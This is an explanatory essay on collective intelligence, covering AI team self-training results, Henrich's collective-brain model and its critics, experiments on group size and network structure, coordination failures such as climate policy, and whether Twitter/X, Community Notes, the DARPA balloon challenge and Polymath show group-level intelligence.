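|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3% | 42.3% | 19.0 points |
| First | 85.7% | 61.0% | 24.7 |
| Second | 93.7% | 70.7% | 23.0 |
| Third | 94.0% | 75.2% | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 95.0% | 77.3% | 17.7 |

Each generation was better than the last, but the gains on fresh problems shrank from 29.5 points to 8.0, 2.4 and 2.1. The team's lead over a single member grew at first and then fell below its starting level, because the members kept improving after the team had little room left to improve. Some of the gains may also have come from shorter thinking, since the original model ran out of space on 60 per cent of its attempts and the fourth generation on only 27 per cent.

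Training did more for teamwork itself on problems where the facts were split among members. Over five generations, accuracy rose from 50.9 to 88.6 per cent while the cost of each attempt fell, and the team went from 15 points below pass@n to 23 points above it. Members working alone stayed below 18 per cent throughout, so they had learned to pool their facts rather than to solve the problems without each other's. Teams trained this way also did far better than copies trained only on their own solo work. However, an answer was marked correct if it matched the one the original model usually gave when it had all the facts, so these scores can't show that the trained teams surpassed a fully informed copy of the original.

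The third test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The original team scored zero in every game. After six generations the score was about 4.5 out of 25, and most of the improvement came in the second and third. Teams that trained on games from one fixed generation, instead of on their own latest games, levelled off near 2.9.

He and colleagues argue that the gains shrink because a team learns from problems it can solve only some of the time, and fewer such problems remain as it improves. To keep improving, the team would need a steady supply of new problems of this kind, which this procedure doesn't provide.

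## What whole societies can do that no member can

A team of four can pool nearly all its members' knowledge in a few messages, but a society of millions always has more to share. Its members depend every day on knowledge they don't have, including some that no single person has ever had.

### The pencil and the toaster

In 1958, the American writer Leonard Read published *I, Pencil*, an essay about how an ordinary pencil is made. Loggers felled the cedar on the US west coast, miners dug the graphite in Ceylon, and other people made the lacquer, the glue and the brass band that held the eraser. Read claimed that no single person knew how to make a pencil. The head of the pencil company couldn't have felled the tree, and the miner couldn't have made the graphite into pencil lead. Both also relied on people who made saws, ropes and ships.

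In about 2009, the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to copy a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. He spent nine months and more than £1,000 on it, while a shop sold the original for under £4. Although he had asked experts for advice, his toaster began to melt seconds after he plugged it in. A hobbyist could surely make something simpler, such as a tool that writes.

The main obstacle for one person is time rather than intelligence. Suppose a trade takes five years to learn and a working life lasts forty. One person can then learn eight trades, with no time left to practise any of them, so she cannot make a product that requires fifty trades, however clever she is. In the experiments on AI teams with split facts, a single model that had all the facts did about as well as the team, but no one could know everything that a whole society knows.

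### Prices as messages

Specialists who have never met still have to adjust to one another. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices let them adjust. In his example, if tin becomes scarce, its users only need to notice that it costs more and use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

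A market can direct a scarce good to the buyers who find it hardest to replace, even though none of them knows what the others would pay. Suppose three firms each want a tonne of tin. A solder maker would pay up to $40,000, a bronze foundry up to $30,000, and a toy maker only $20,000, because it could use plastic instead. With three tonnes for sale, all three firms can buy. If a flood closes a mine and only two tonnes reach the market, the price rises above $20,000, the toy maker switches to plastic, and the other two firms get the tin. A planner would have to ask all three firms what the tin was worth to them, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

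Some experimental evidence supports the idea that prices pool knowledge. Yang and Sandberg cite a study in which a prediction market forecast the rates of an epidemic disease more accurately than extrapolation from past trends did. But prices reflect what buyers can pay as well as what they need, so a rich collector can outbid a hospital. Prices also leave out harm to people who aren't part of the sale, such as those living downwind of the smelter.

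### Memory that outlives its members

A society also has to keep what it learned from people who are now dead. The Sumerian scribe's tablets were an early way to do this, and laws, textbooks and technical standards do it today. An electrician who follows the wiring code benefits from lessons from fires that happened before she was born, whether or not she has heard of them.

Written records can leave out a crucial part of a skill. In the 1980s, the United States made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant, but its product didn't work properly. They found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern methods removed, and that the original workers hadn't known it mattered. The organisation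 had used a technique that none of its members fully understood, so when it lost the routine, nobody could supply the missing piece from memory.

### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks much of human technology has developed without anyone fully understanding it. He calls a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". Its members copy methods that seem to work, change them by accident or on purpose, and sometimes combine two into a third. Better versions tend to spread even if nobody can say why they are better.

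One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon make it safe through days of scraping, grating, washing and waiting. Poorly processed cassava can taste fine and cause illness only after years, so a cook could hardly discover from her own experience which steps protect her family, and she does better to copy them all.

On this account, a society's inventiveness depends on how many minds it has, how well they are connected and how accurately they copy one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* adds a fourth factor, the diversity of ideas in circulation. It claims that innovations emerge from a population, "requiring a specific innovator no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron".

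Faithful copying matters because errors accumulate over the steps of a procedure. If learners copy each step of a 20-step procedure correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent will get the whole procedure right. If they copy each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent will. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on social learning evolved large brains and more social learning under a wide range of conditions, but only if copying was more than about 85 per cent faithful. Populations that began with mostly solitary learners needed almost perfect copying to do the same.

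Henrich published a mathematical model of the effect of numbers in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight. Let α measure how far a typical copy falls short, β how much the copies vary, and N the number of people who learn from one another. The best person then exceeds the average by about β ln N, and the average skill changes in each generation by

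Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

If α is 7 and β is 1, a population of 300 loses about 0.7 points of skill per generation, while one of 3,000 gains about 1.6. Skill holds steady at a population of about 620, or about 1,700 for a harder skill with an α of 8. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills even if its members are as clever as their ancestors.

In Henrich's model, each additional person helps less than the one before, as in Miles's model of a company that picks the best of many suggestions. But Miles's company picks only once, while each generation in Henrich's model starts from the best result of the previous one. A society can therefore arrive at inventions far beyond what any member could have come up with alone, even if no single step was remarkable.

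### Arrowheads and fishing nets

The best-known test of the claim about numbers is an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, 366 male students watched a video showing how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net. They then played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In each of 15 rounds, they drew one of the tools, and the game calculated how much food each design would bring in. After each round, they saw the other members' scores and had 40 seconds to study how to build a tool.

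The net was the more complex tool, and small groups often gave it up:

| Group size | Groups in which someone still made a net in the last round | Share | Share expected from numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 15 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 11 of 12 | 92% | 97% |

The last column uses an estimate from *Derex et al. reply* (Derex 2014) that a player alone would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the end. The expected share is then pass@n for a 20 per cent chance of success, or 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The estimate comes from the same players, so we should expect it to fit reasonably well. Even so, the number of people in the larger groups is enough to explain their success at keeping the net.

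Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex replied that members of larger groups were, if anything, more likely to make nets, though this difference could be due to chance. He also argued that theorists expect group size to matter mainly through numbers alone. That is a fair defence of Henrich's model, but a group that keeps a skill because one of its sixteen members happens to remember it has not thought of anything that its members hadn't. Derex and colleagues also found that larger groups improved their tools more, which is better evidence that members learned from one another.

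Other experiments have had mixed results on how much it helps to have more people to learn from. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi found that having more people to learn from helped 80 participants with jigsaw puzzles. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues on tasks such as tying complex knots. Participants who could learn from five people in the previous generation made much more progress than those who could learn from only one. But in the paper-plane experiment of *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, designs improved over the generations only when each person had one predecessor to learn from, rather than two or four. The larger groups had produced better planes to copy, but the participants may have had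 too many designs to keep in mind.

### Why too much contact can hurt

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the effect of how group members are connected rather than how many there are. They put 144 students in 24 groups of six and asked each student to develop a medicine against an imaginary virus. Each attempt combined three ingredients, with repeats allowed, so the six starting ingredients gave 56 possible mixtures. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient, one starting path A and the other path B. After three discoveries on one path, a player could progress only by combining the third discovery on path A with the third on path B.

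In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 rounds. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs, which worked in isolation for 36 rounds and then occasionally exchanged a visitor.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third discovery on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third discovery on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

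The fully connected groups did better at first. But players quickly adopted any discovery that raised their scores, so everyone ended up on the same path, and on average these groups found their best medicine after only 35 rounds. The isolated pairs often took different paths, and their visitors then combined the two halves of the answer. All seven partly connected groups that made both third discoveries combined them. Of the five that failed, three had pairs that all happened to choose the same path. In the other two, pairs on the less successful path abandoned it after a visit.

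A split as lopsided as seven groups to none would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. But Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required both paths, and they made copying easy. They point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory may lose skills before anyone visits, so an intermediate level of contact is probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) also found in the simulations in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate fragmentation worked best. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, more connected groups did better on problems where any solution can be reached from any other.

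These partly connected groups did something that their members would have been unlikely to do alone. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an earlier experiment that compared groups and individuals directly, using people and simulated learners. The groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. Part of their advantage may have come from the extra hours of work that a group puts in. The players' own reasoning also contributed a good deal to their inventions, which weakens the comparison with neurons, because an inventor usually understands some of the problem and a neuron understands none of it.

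### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

The archaeologist Rhys Jones had argued that Tasmanians' technology slowly declined after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich built his 2004 model to explain this decline and attributed it to Tasmanians losing contact with a much larger pool of people to learn from.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). The only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which they probably stopped making about 4,000 years ago. To make one, a person breaks a long bone and rubs the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, although in Henrich's model the hardest skills should disappear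 first. The loss also came at least 6,000 years after Tasmanians were isolated, which leaves plenty of time for other causes.

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that people copy the most skilled person they can find. They argue that most people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size would make no difference if everyone learned only from them. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people typically learn from their parents first and then from anyone who does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already covered the case where people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of his equation by p, so skills change more slowly, but the break-even population stays the same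 unless p is zero. Henrich's reply is convincing, since few societies can consist entirely of people who never learn from a more skilled neighbour.

Field studies provide a more direct test. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Mark Collard, who co-wrote the critique of Henrich, had found a similar pattern with Ruttle and other colleagues. Their 2013 paper, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, reports that population size predicted both the variety and the complexity of tools among 40 farming and herding peoples.

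But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only two found that size mattered. Four found that complexity was related only to measures of environmental risk. Larger societies also have more specialists, who get more practice, so even the positive results may not confirm Henrich's mechanism.

Henrich and colleagues answer that what matters is how many people someone can learn from, not the census count. A band of 200 people who regularly trade with ten other bands may have 2,000 people to learn from. This is reasonable, but it also makes the theory easy to defend against contrary evidence unless researchers measure contact separately. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* examines how to convert a census into an effective population size, which depends on who learns from whom. If many people copy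 one teacher, for example, the effective population can be much smaller than the census.

In their *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen and colleagues say that they never dismissed population size altogether, only its recent use to explain the archaeological record. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Experiments show that larger numbers and more contact can help, with exceptions such as the paper-plane experiment. The field evidence is better for farmers than for hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania is a poor example of the effect of population size. None of this casts much doubt on the claim that societies have techniques no individual could have invented, because the dispute is about why some societies have more of them than others.

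### A new problem for everyone

A general intelligence must also be able to handle new problems, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. The work relied on decades of RNA research, factories that could produce the ingredients, and a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers. No individual could have done all of this, even if eight billion people had each tried separately. People had to combine partial answers, many of which others had found for different purposes.

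Societies have done the same in farming, medicine, engineering and mathematics, which is good evidence that large societies have general intelligence. It is less clear whether to credit one system or several. Universities, companies, regulators and volunteers each did part of the work on the vaccine, and they often competed.

Vaccine distribution went much worse. At the end of 2021, when many people in rich countries had received three doses, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received even one. Vaccinating more of the world might have slowed the spread of the virus for everyone, but each government answered to its own citizens.

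### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Climate policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each country's emissions cuts cost it $3 billion a year and prevent $1 billion of damage in every one of the ten. If they all cut, each pays $3 billion and avoids $10 billion of damage, a net gain of $7 billion. But a country's own cuts cost it $3 billion and save it only $1 billion, so it does better by not cutting, whatever the others do.

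Ten separate governments might not make the cuts that one owner of all ten countries would make at once, even if every minister understood the sums. Cleverer ministers wouldn't necessarily help, because ignorance wouldn't be the cause. Ordinary market prices don't solve the problem either, because a buyer of petrol doesn't pay for the damage its fumes do abroad.

Real countries also differ in what they stand to lose, so a coal exporter and a low-lying island may both act sensibly and still support opposite policies. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. The United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again. Annual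 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1992 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

Meanwhile, engineers and manufacturers cut the cost of electricity from large solar plants by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Societies that struggled to agree on a plan still made one of its main tools much cheaper. They didn't need a shared goal to do this, because a firm could profit from making a better solar panel.

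Yang and Sandberg think it is too narrow to treat such failures only as games with a few players and fixed rules, because people can also invent new ways to cooperate. They give the example of the small network of atmospheric scientists who documented ozone loss and got international organisations to respond. The resulting treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave governments an economic reason to join. The ozone problem was also much easier to solve than climate change, because a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and soon had substitutes, whereas almost everyone uses fossil fuels. Humanity can act as a single agent, but so far it has done so mainly when the cost was low or the rules made it expensive to refuse.

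### What one competent person does better

Societies are often slower than a person to act on what they know. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that industry had contaminated the environment with far more lead than occurs naturally. Leaded petrol was a major source, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021, 56 years later. A woman who learns that there is lead in her drinking water can stop drinking it the same day because she has nobody to persuade. Patterson faced an industry that profited from the delay. Slow decisions are useful when they give people time to find mistakes, but that is a weak justification for waiting half a century to remove lead from petrol.

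A society can also fail to keep to a plan even if none of its members ever changes their mind. Suppose a parliament has three equal blocs, which rank three climate policies as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Carbon tax | Subsidies | Do nothing |
| Bloc 2 | Subsidies | Do nothing | Carbon tax |
| Bloc 3 | Do nothing | Carbon tax | Subsidies |

Two blocs prefer the tax to subsidies, two prefer subsidies to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to the tax. Whatever the current policy is, a majority would vote to replace it, so the parliament could keep changing policy forever. Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century. As in the court with three judges, the majority is inconsistent although every member is consistent. Parliaments usually avoid the problem with party discipline, or with rules about who may propose a vote and when.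 The final policy may then depend on those rules as much as on what the members want.

Societies often deal with these weaknesses by letting one person decide. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and most countries still put one commander in charge of a military operation. This makes decisions faster and more consistent, but their quality depends heavily on one person's judgement.

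## Whether an online network such as Twitter thinks as one system

Unlike a parliament, the users of Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in 2023, have no procedure for deciding what the network as a whole believes or will do. Musk called it a super-intelligence in November 2022 because its users interact billions of times a day. In remarks collected by the online library organism.earth, he also calls Google, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, together with their users, "giant cybernetic collectives", and he considers a company a cybernetic collective too.

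If a cybernetic collective is any group of people and machines, Twitter is one. To be a super-intelligence, it would also have to solve problems better than people can. The number of interactions on Twitter is poor evidence that it does, since two people can exchange insults a thousand times without learning anything.

### Neurons, zebras and users

Bak-Coleman interprets Musk as comparing Twitter to a brain, and objects that neurons are a poor model for people. A brain's neurons share the same DNA and live or die together, so none of them gains by cheating another. But Twitter's users compete for attention, money and votes, and someone who invents a shocking story can gain followers while misinforming everyone who believes it.

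A group can function even when its members compete. Bak-Coleman gives the example of zebras, which compete for food but take turns standing guard. Markets benefit from competition, because a trader who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. Twitter offers no comparable reward for correcting a false post, and the correction may attract less attention than the post did.

Bak-Coleman also argues that animal groups work well because they are small or consist of smaller units, and because each animal pays attention to only a few neighbours. In models of such groups, changing the size or structure usually makes the group perform worse. A worldwide social network has none of these limits. He suspects that few, if any, of its possible designs would produce intelligent collective behaviour, and that those few might be unprofitable or conflict with free speech. He doesn't measure how well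 Twitter performs, so his argument is a reason for doubt rather than a refutation.

### A million opinions worth five

X had about 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb in Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). If that many people independently guessed a quantity, with no tendency to guess too high or too low, their average would be almost exactly right. But people on the same network read the same headlines and each other's posts, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

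Suppose they are estimating the size of a crowd at a protest. Part of each person's error is private, such as a slip in counting, and part is shared, such as the effect of a misleading photograph that everyone has seen. Averaging removes the private errors but leaves the shared one. If r is the average correlation between two people's errors, the average of n opinions is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

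n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n correlated opinions has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of k independent opinions has an error variance of σ²/k. Setting these equal and solving for k gives the formula.

| Correlation between errors | 8 people | 100 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 50 | 100 |
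| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a million people's estimates is only as accurate as the average of five independent ones. If each person is typically wrong by 1,000, the average will typically be wrong by about 447. In a large crowd, the equivalent number of independent people approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so halving the correlation doubles that number, while adding another million people changes it by almost nothing.

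Yang and Sandberg describe the "surprisingly popular" method, which can sometimes recover knowledge that an average would hide. People give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 per cent say "yes", but on average people predict that 75 per cent will. "No" is then more popular than people expected, probably because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others make this mistake. The method correctly picks "no", whereas a majority vote would pick "yes".

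The formula applies to averages and doesn't limit what a crowd can do in other ways. For example, if a million people are looking for a lost dog, only one of them has to see it.

### Seeing other people's guesses

The formula treats the correlation as fixed, but people on a network can change their minds when they see what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether this helps. They put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer, answered every question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between answers, students saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's individual guesses.

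When students saw other people's guesses, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, so an outsider who consulted the group would have seen more agreement but learned less about the answer. The students nevertheless became more confident.

It may seem odd that people can learn from one another without improving the group's estimate. The diversity prediction theorem, which Lorenz and colleagues use, explains how this can happen. With all errors squared,

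collective error = average individual error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and their own mean. Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their mean is 105, so the collective error is 25, which is an average individual error of 650 minus a diversity of 625. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 95 and 115. Both guesses are now better, and the average individual error has fallen to 125. But diversity has fallen to 100, so the collective error is still 25.

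Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result. Their participants guessed things like the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. They then revised their guesses twice, each time after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to. Each network had 40 members. In the decentralised networks, everyone was connected to four others. In the centralised ones, one person was connected to everyone else, and the others were connected only to that person.

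Over 13 trials, the average error of the decentralised groups fell by about 11 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with improvement in 12 of the trials. Their guesses also became much less diverse, so a group can improve while losing diversity. The centralised groups were more likely to get worse, according to the summary of the experiment in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*.

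The decentralised groups could improve because people with worse guesses tended to revise them more. For example, if the truth is 100 and three people guess 110, 150 and 190, their mean is 150. If only the third person revises, coming down to 170, the mean falls to about 143. In a centralised network, everyone else sees only the central person's guess, so the group moves towards that guess whether or not it is right.

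### Why the two experiments differ

The students in Zurich all saw the same information and nobody had a special position, so their network was not centralised. Their case therefore counts against the idea that influence helps in decentralised groups and hurts in centralised ones.

The results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that collective error fell slightly when students saw other people's guesses, especially when they saw the average. Lorenz's groups were less than a third the size of Becker's, so chance had a larger effect on each group's result.

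The questions differed too. Many of the Zurich students had little idea of even the right order of magnitude. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first guesses was 2,644 because a few were enormous. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and came to 132. However, the students who saw an average saw the ordinary mean, which was misleading. Becker's team used some questions with percentages for answers, which limited how high a guess could be.

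In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including these two. They found that the best structure depends on how people's first guesses are spread. When the guesses are spread fairly evenly around their mean, equal influence works better. When a few are far too high, giving one person extra influence can help.

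They model this as a weighted average. If a share ω of the influence goes to one randomly chosen person, the group's estimate is

ω × (that person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (the mean of all the guesses)

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and the tenth guesses 10,000. The mean is 1,090. If one of the nine has a third of the influence, the estimate falls to 760, which is closer but still far too high. There is a 10 per cent chance that the influential person is the one who guessed 10,000, in which case the estimate rises to 4,060.

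This explains some of the conflict between the experiments, but it gives little reason for optimism about Twitter. The model picks the influential person at random, whereas someone on Twitter may become influential by making extreme claims.

### The shape of Twitter

Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, reviews research on estimation and problem-solving. He concludes that groups estimate most reliably when no one is much more central than anyone else, though the study by Almaatouq's team shows exceptions. He also concludes that groups solve complex problems better when information takes many steps to cross the network, which fits the results of the experiment with imaginary medicines.

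A few Twitter accounts have enormous audiences, and Elon Musk's has more than 200 million followers. Information also travels between users in very few steps. Haewoon Kwak and colleagues mapped the network in 2009 and found that two users were, on average, only about four links apart. Trending topics and recommended posts shorten the path further by showing people what is popular among strangers.

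Popularity can be a poor guide to quality. In an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, people chose songs to download from a website. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, almost any song of average quality could become a hit if it happened to get an early lead. Likes on a post have a similar weakness, because ten thousand of them may reflect a few early judgements that everyone else followed rather than ten thousand separate ones.

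A fast network with large hubs can warn people about a flood within minutes. Centola notes that news and gossip spread well through short paths, while complex knowledge and unfamiliar behaviour usually spread better through tight clusters, where people hear about them from several contacts. So Twitter's structure suits spreading simple messages much better than working on a hard problem.

### Which stories travel furthest

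If Twitter worked like a good scientific community, true stories would usually spread further than false ones. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral tested this in a 2018 paper, *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced how they spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Their data included about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and its retweets, involving about three million people.

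False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, but the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. People were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. Removing the bots they detected did not change the overall result, so human users were mainly responsible. The researchers suggest that false stories spread more partly because they differed more from what people had recently seen.

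These results count against the idea that the network sorts truth from falsehood by itself, but they don't show that most of what people read on Twitter was false. Fact-checkers choose stories that are already doubtful or widely shared, not ordinary weather reports. Some people also retweet a story to mock it.

Small differences in a post's appeal can produce large differences in its reach. If each share leads on average to 0.8 further shares, a post will get about five shares in total, counting the first, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If each leads to 0.9, it will get about ten. A false story that is slightly more tempting to share can therefore spread twice as far. Making people slightly less willing to share it could likewise greatly reduce its spread, if done early.

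### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X's main remedy of this kind is Community Notes. As R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains, volunteers write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful.

Suppose two-thirds of the raters on Community Notes are on the left and one-third are on the right. If 95 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right find one note helpful, it has 67 per cent support overall. If 65 per cent of each side find another note helpful, it has 65 per cent support. An ordinary vote would favour the first note, but Community Notes favours the second because it has support from both sides.

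X infers people's perspectives from how they have rated other notes. The basic version of its published algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The product fᵤfₙ is the part of the rating that comes from a match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people in general, and X normally displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40. This rule fits the formula for correlated opinions. People who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among allies.

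Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reposts after a note appears with the change over the same period in posts without one. The later version of their study, summarised in the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, covers more than 431 million reposts of about 237,000 posts. Notes reduced further spread by an average of 61.2 per cent and made users 94.3 per cent more likely to delete their posts.

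Researchers at the University of Rochester made a narrower comparison and found a smaller effect on deletions. They studied 264,600 posts, comparing those whose notes had just reached the threshold for public display with those whose notes had just missed it and were visible only to Community Notes contributors. Users were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post if its note was public. Notes just above and just below the threshold should be similar in quality, so this is good evidence that public correction itself changes what people do.

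Notes usually arrive late. Posts get most of their views in the first few hours, but ISD (2025), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. If two-thirds of a post's reposts come before the note, cutting later reposts by 61 per cent reduces the total by only about 20 per cent. ISD also argues that the need for agreement may keep notes off the most controversial posts, and that volunteers can't keep up during a crisis such as a hurricane.

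AI models may make the system faster. X began letting AI accounts write notes in late 2025, and 24 were active in the seven months to March 2026. The R Street Institute's announcement, *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, concludes that they do better than human writers. Human volunteers still rate the notes, so each note will have to wait for people on different sides to agree, even if AI writes it faster.

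Community Notes is the best evidence that Twitter can correct its own errors, but it does not support Musk's reasoning. X had to recruit volunteers, give them a specific job and design a rule for combining their judgements, because the billions of daily interactions didn't produce the corrections by themselves.

### Ten red balloons

Online networks can do much more when someone organises them around a task. On 5 December 2009, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons across the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, after recruiting about 4,400 people in the previous day and a half.

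The team's main idea was a way to share the prize. The person who found a balloon would get $2,000, whoever had invited that person would get $1,000, the inviter's own inviter would get $500, and so on. However long the chain was, the payments for one balloon could not exceed $4,000, so the prize was enough for all ten. The scheme gave people a reason to tell friends about the search, particularly friends who lived far away, whereas a reward for the finder alone would have made every friend they told a rival.

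A large crowd has a great advantage in this kind of search because it doesn't matter if most members find nothing. If each of 4,400 people had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a particular balloon, the chance that at least one would see it (pass@n) was almost 99 per cent. Recognising the right answer was harder, because most of the more than 200 reports the team received were wrong and some were faked. The team had to compare reports and check details such as where they had been sent from.

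No individual could have searched the whole country in nine hours, but the problem divided easily and people only had to pass on a simple message. Fast networks are good at such tasks. This is an impressive example of a group doing more than one person could, and faster, but the participants didn't need to think of anything they couldn't have thought of alone.

### Mathematics in public

Polymath was a harder test. It began in January 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether large numbers of people could solve a mathematical problem together, and invited anyone to join. He suggested that people post even small or half-formed ideas instead of developing them alone.

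The problem concerned a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. A three-by-three board has two dimensions, a three-by-three-by-three cube has three, and mathematicians can define boards with any number. The density Hales–Jewett theorem for lines of three implies that on a board with enough dimensions, filling any fixed share of the cells, even 1 per cent, always completes a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 with advanced techniques, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

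After 37 days, he announced that the problem was probably solved. By then, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totalling some 170,000 words. They had also found a way to extend the proof to lines of any length. Participants criticised and built on each other's ideas in public, so they were collaborating, not just searching for someone who already knew the answer.

Polymath is weaker evidence about ordinary people because two of its leading participants, Gowers and Terence Tao, had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. With 27 contributors, it was also closer in size to a large team than to Twitter. We don't know whether Gowers and Tao would have found the proof by themselves, or how long they would have taken.

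The group in a later Polymath project was extremely good at improving a known method, but individuals came up with the new one. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. Polymath participants improved his argument and reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a different and simpler method, and Tao independently had a similar idea at about the same time. A group that included Maynard used the new method to reach 246.

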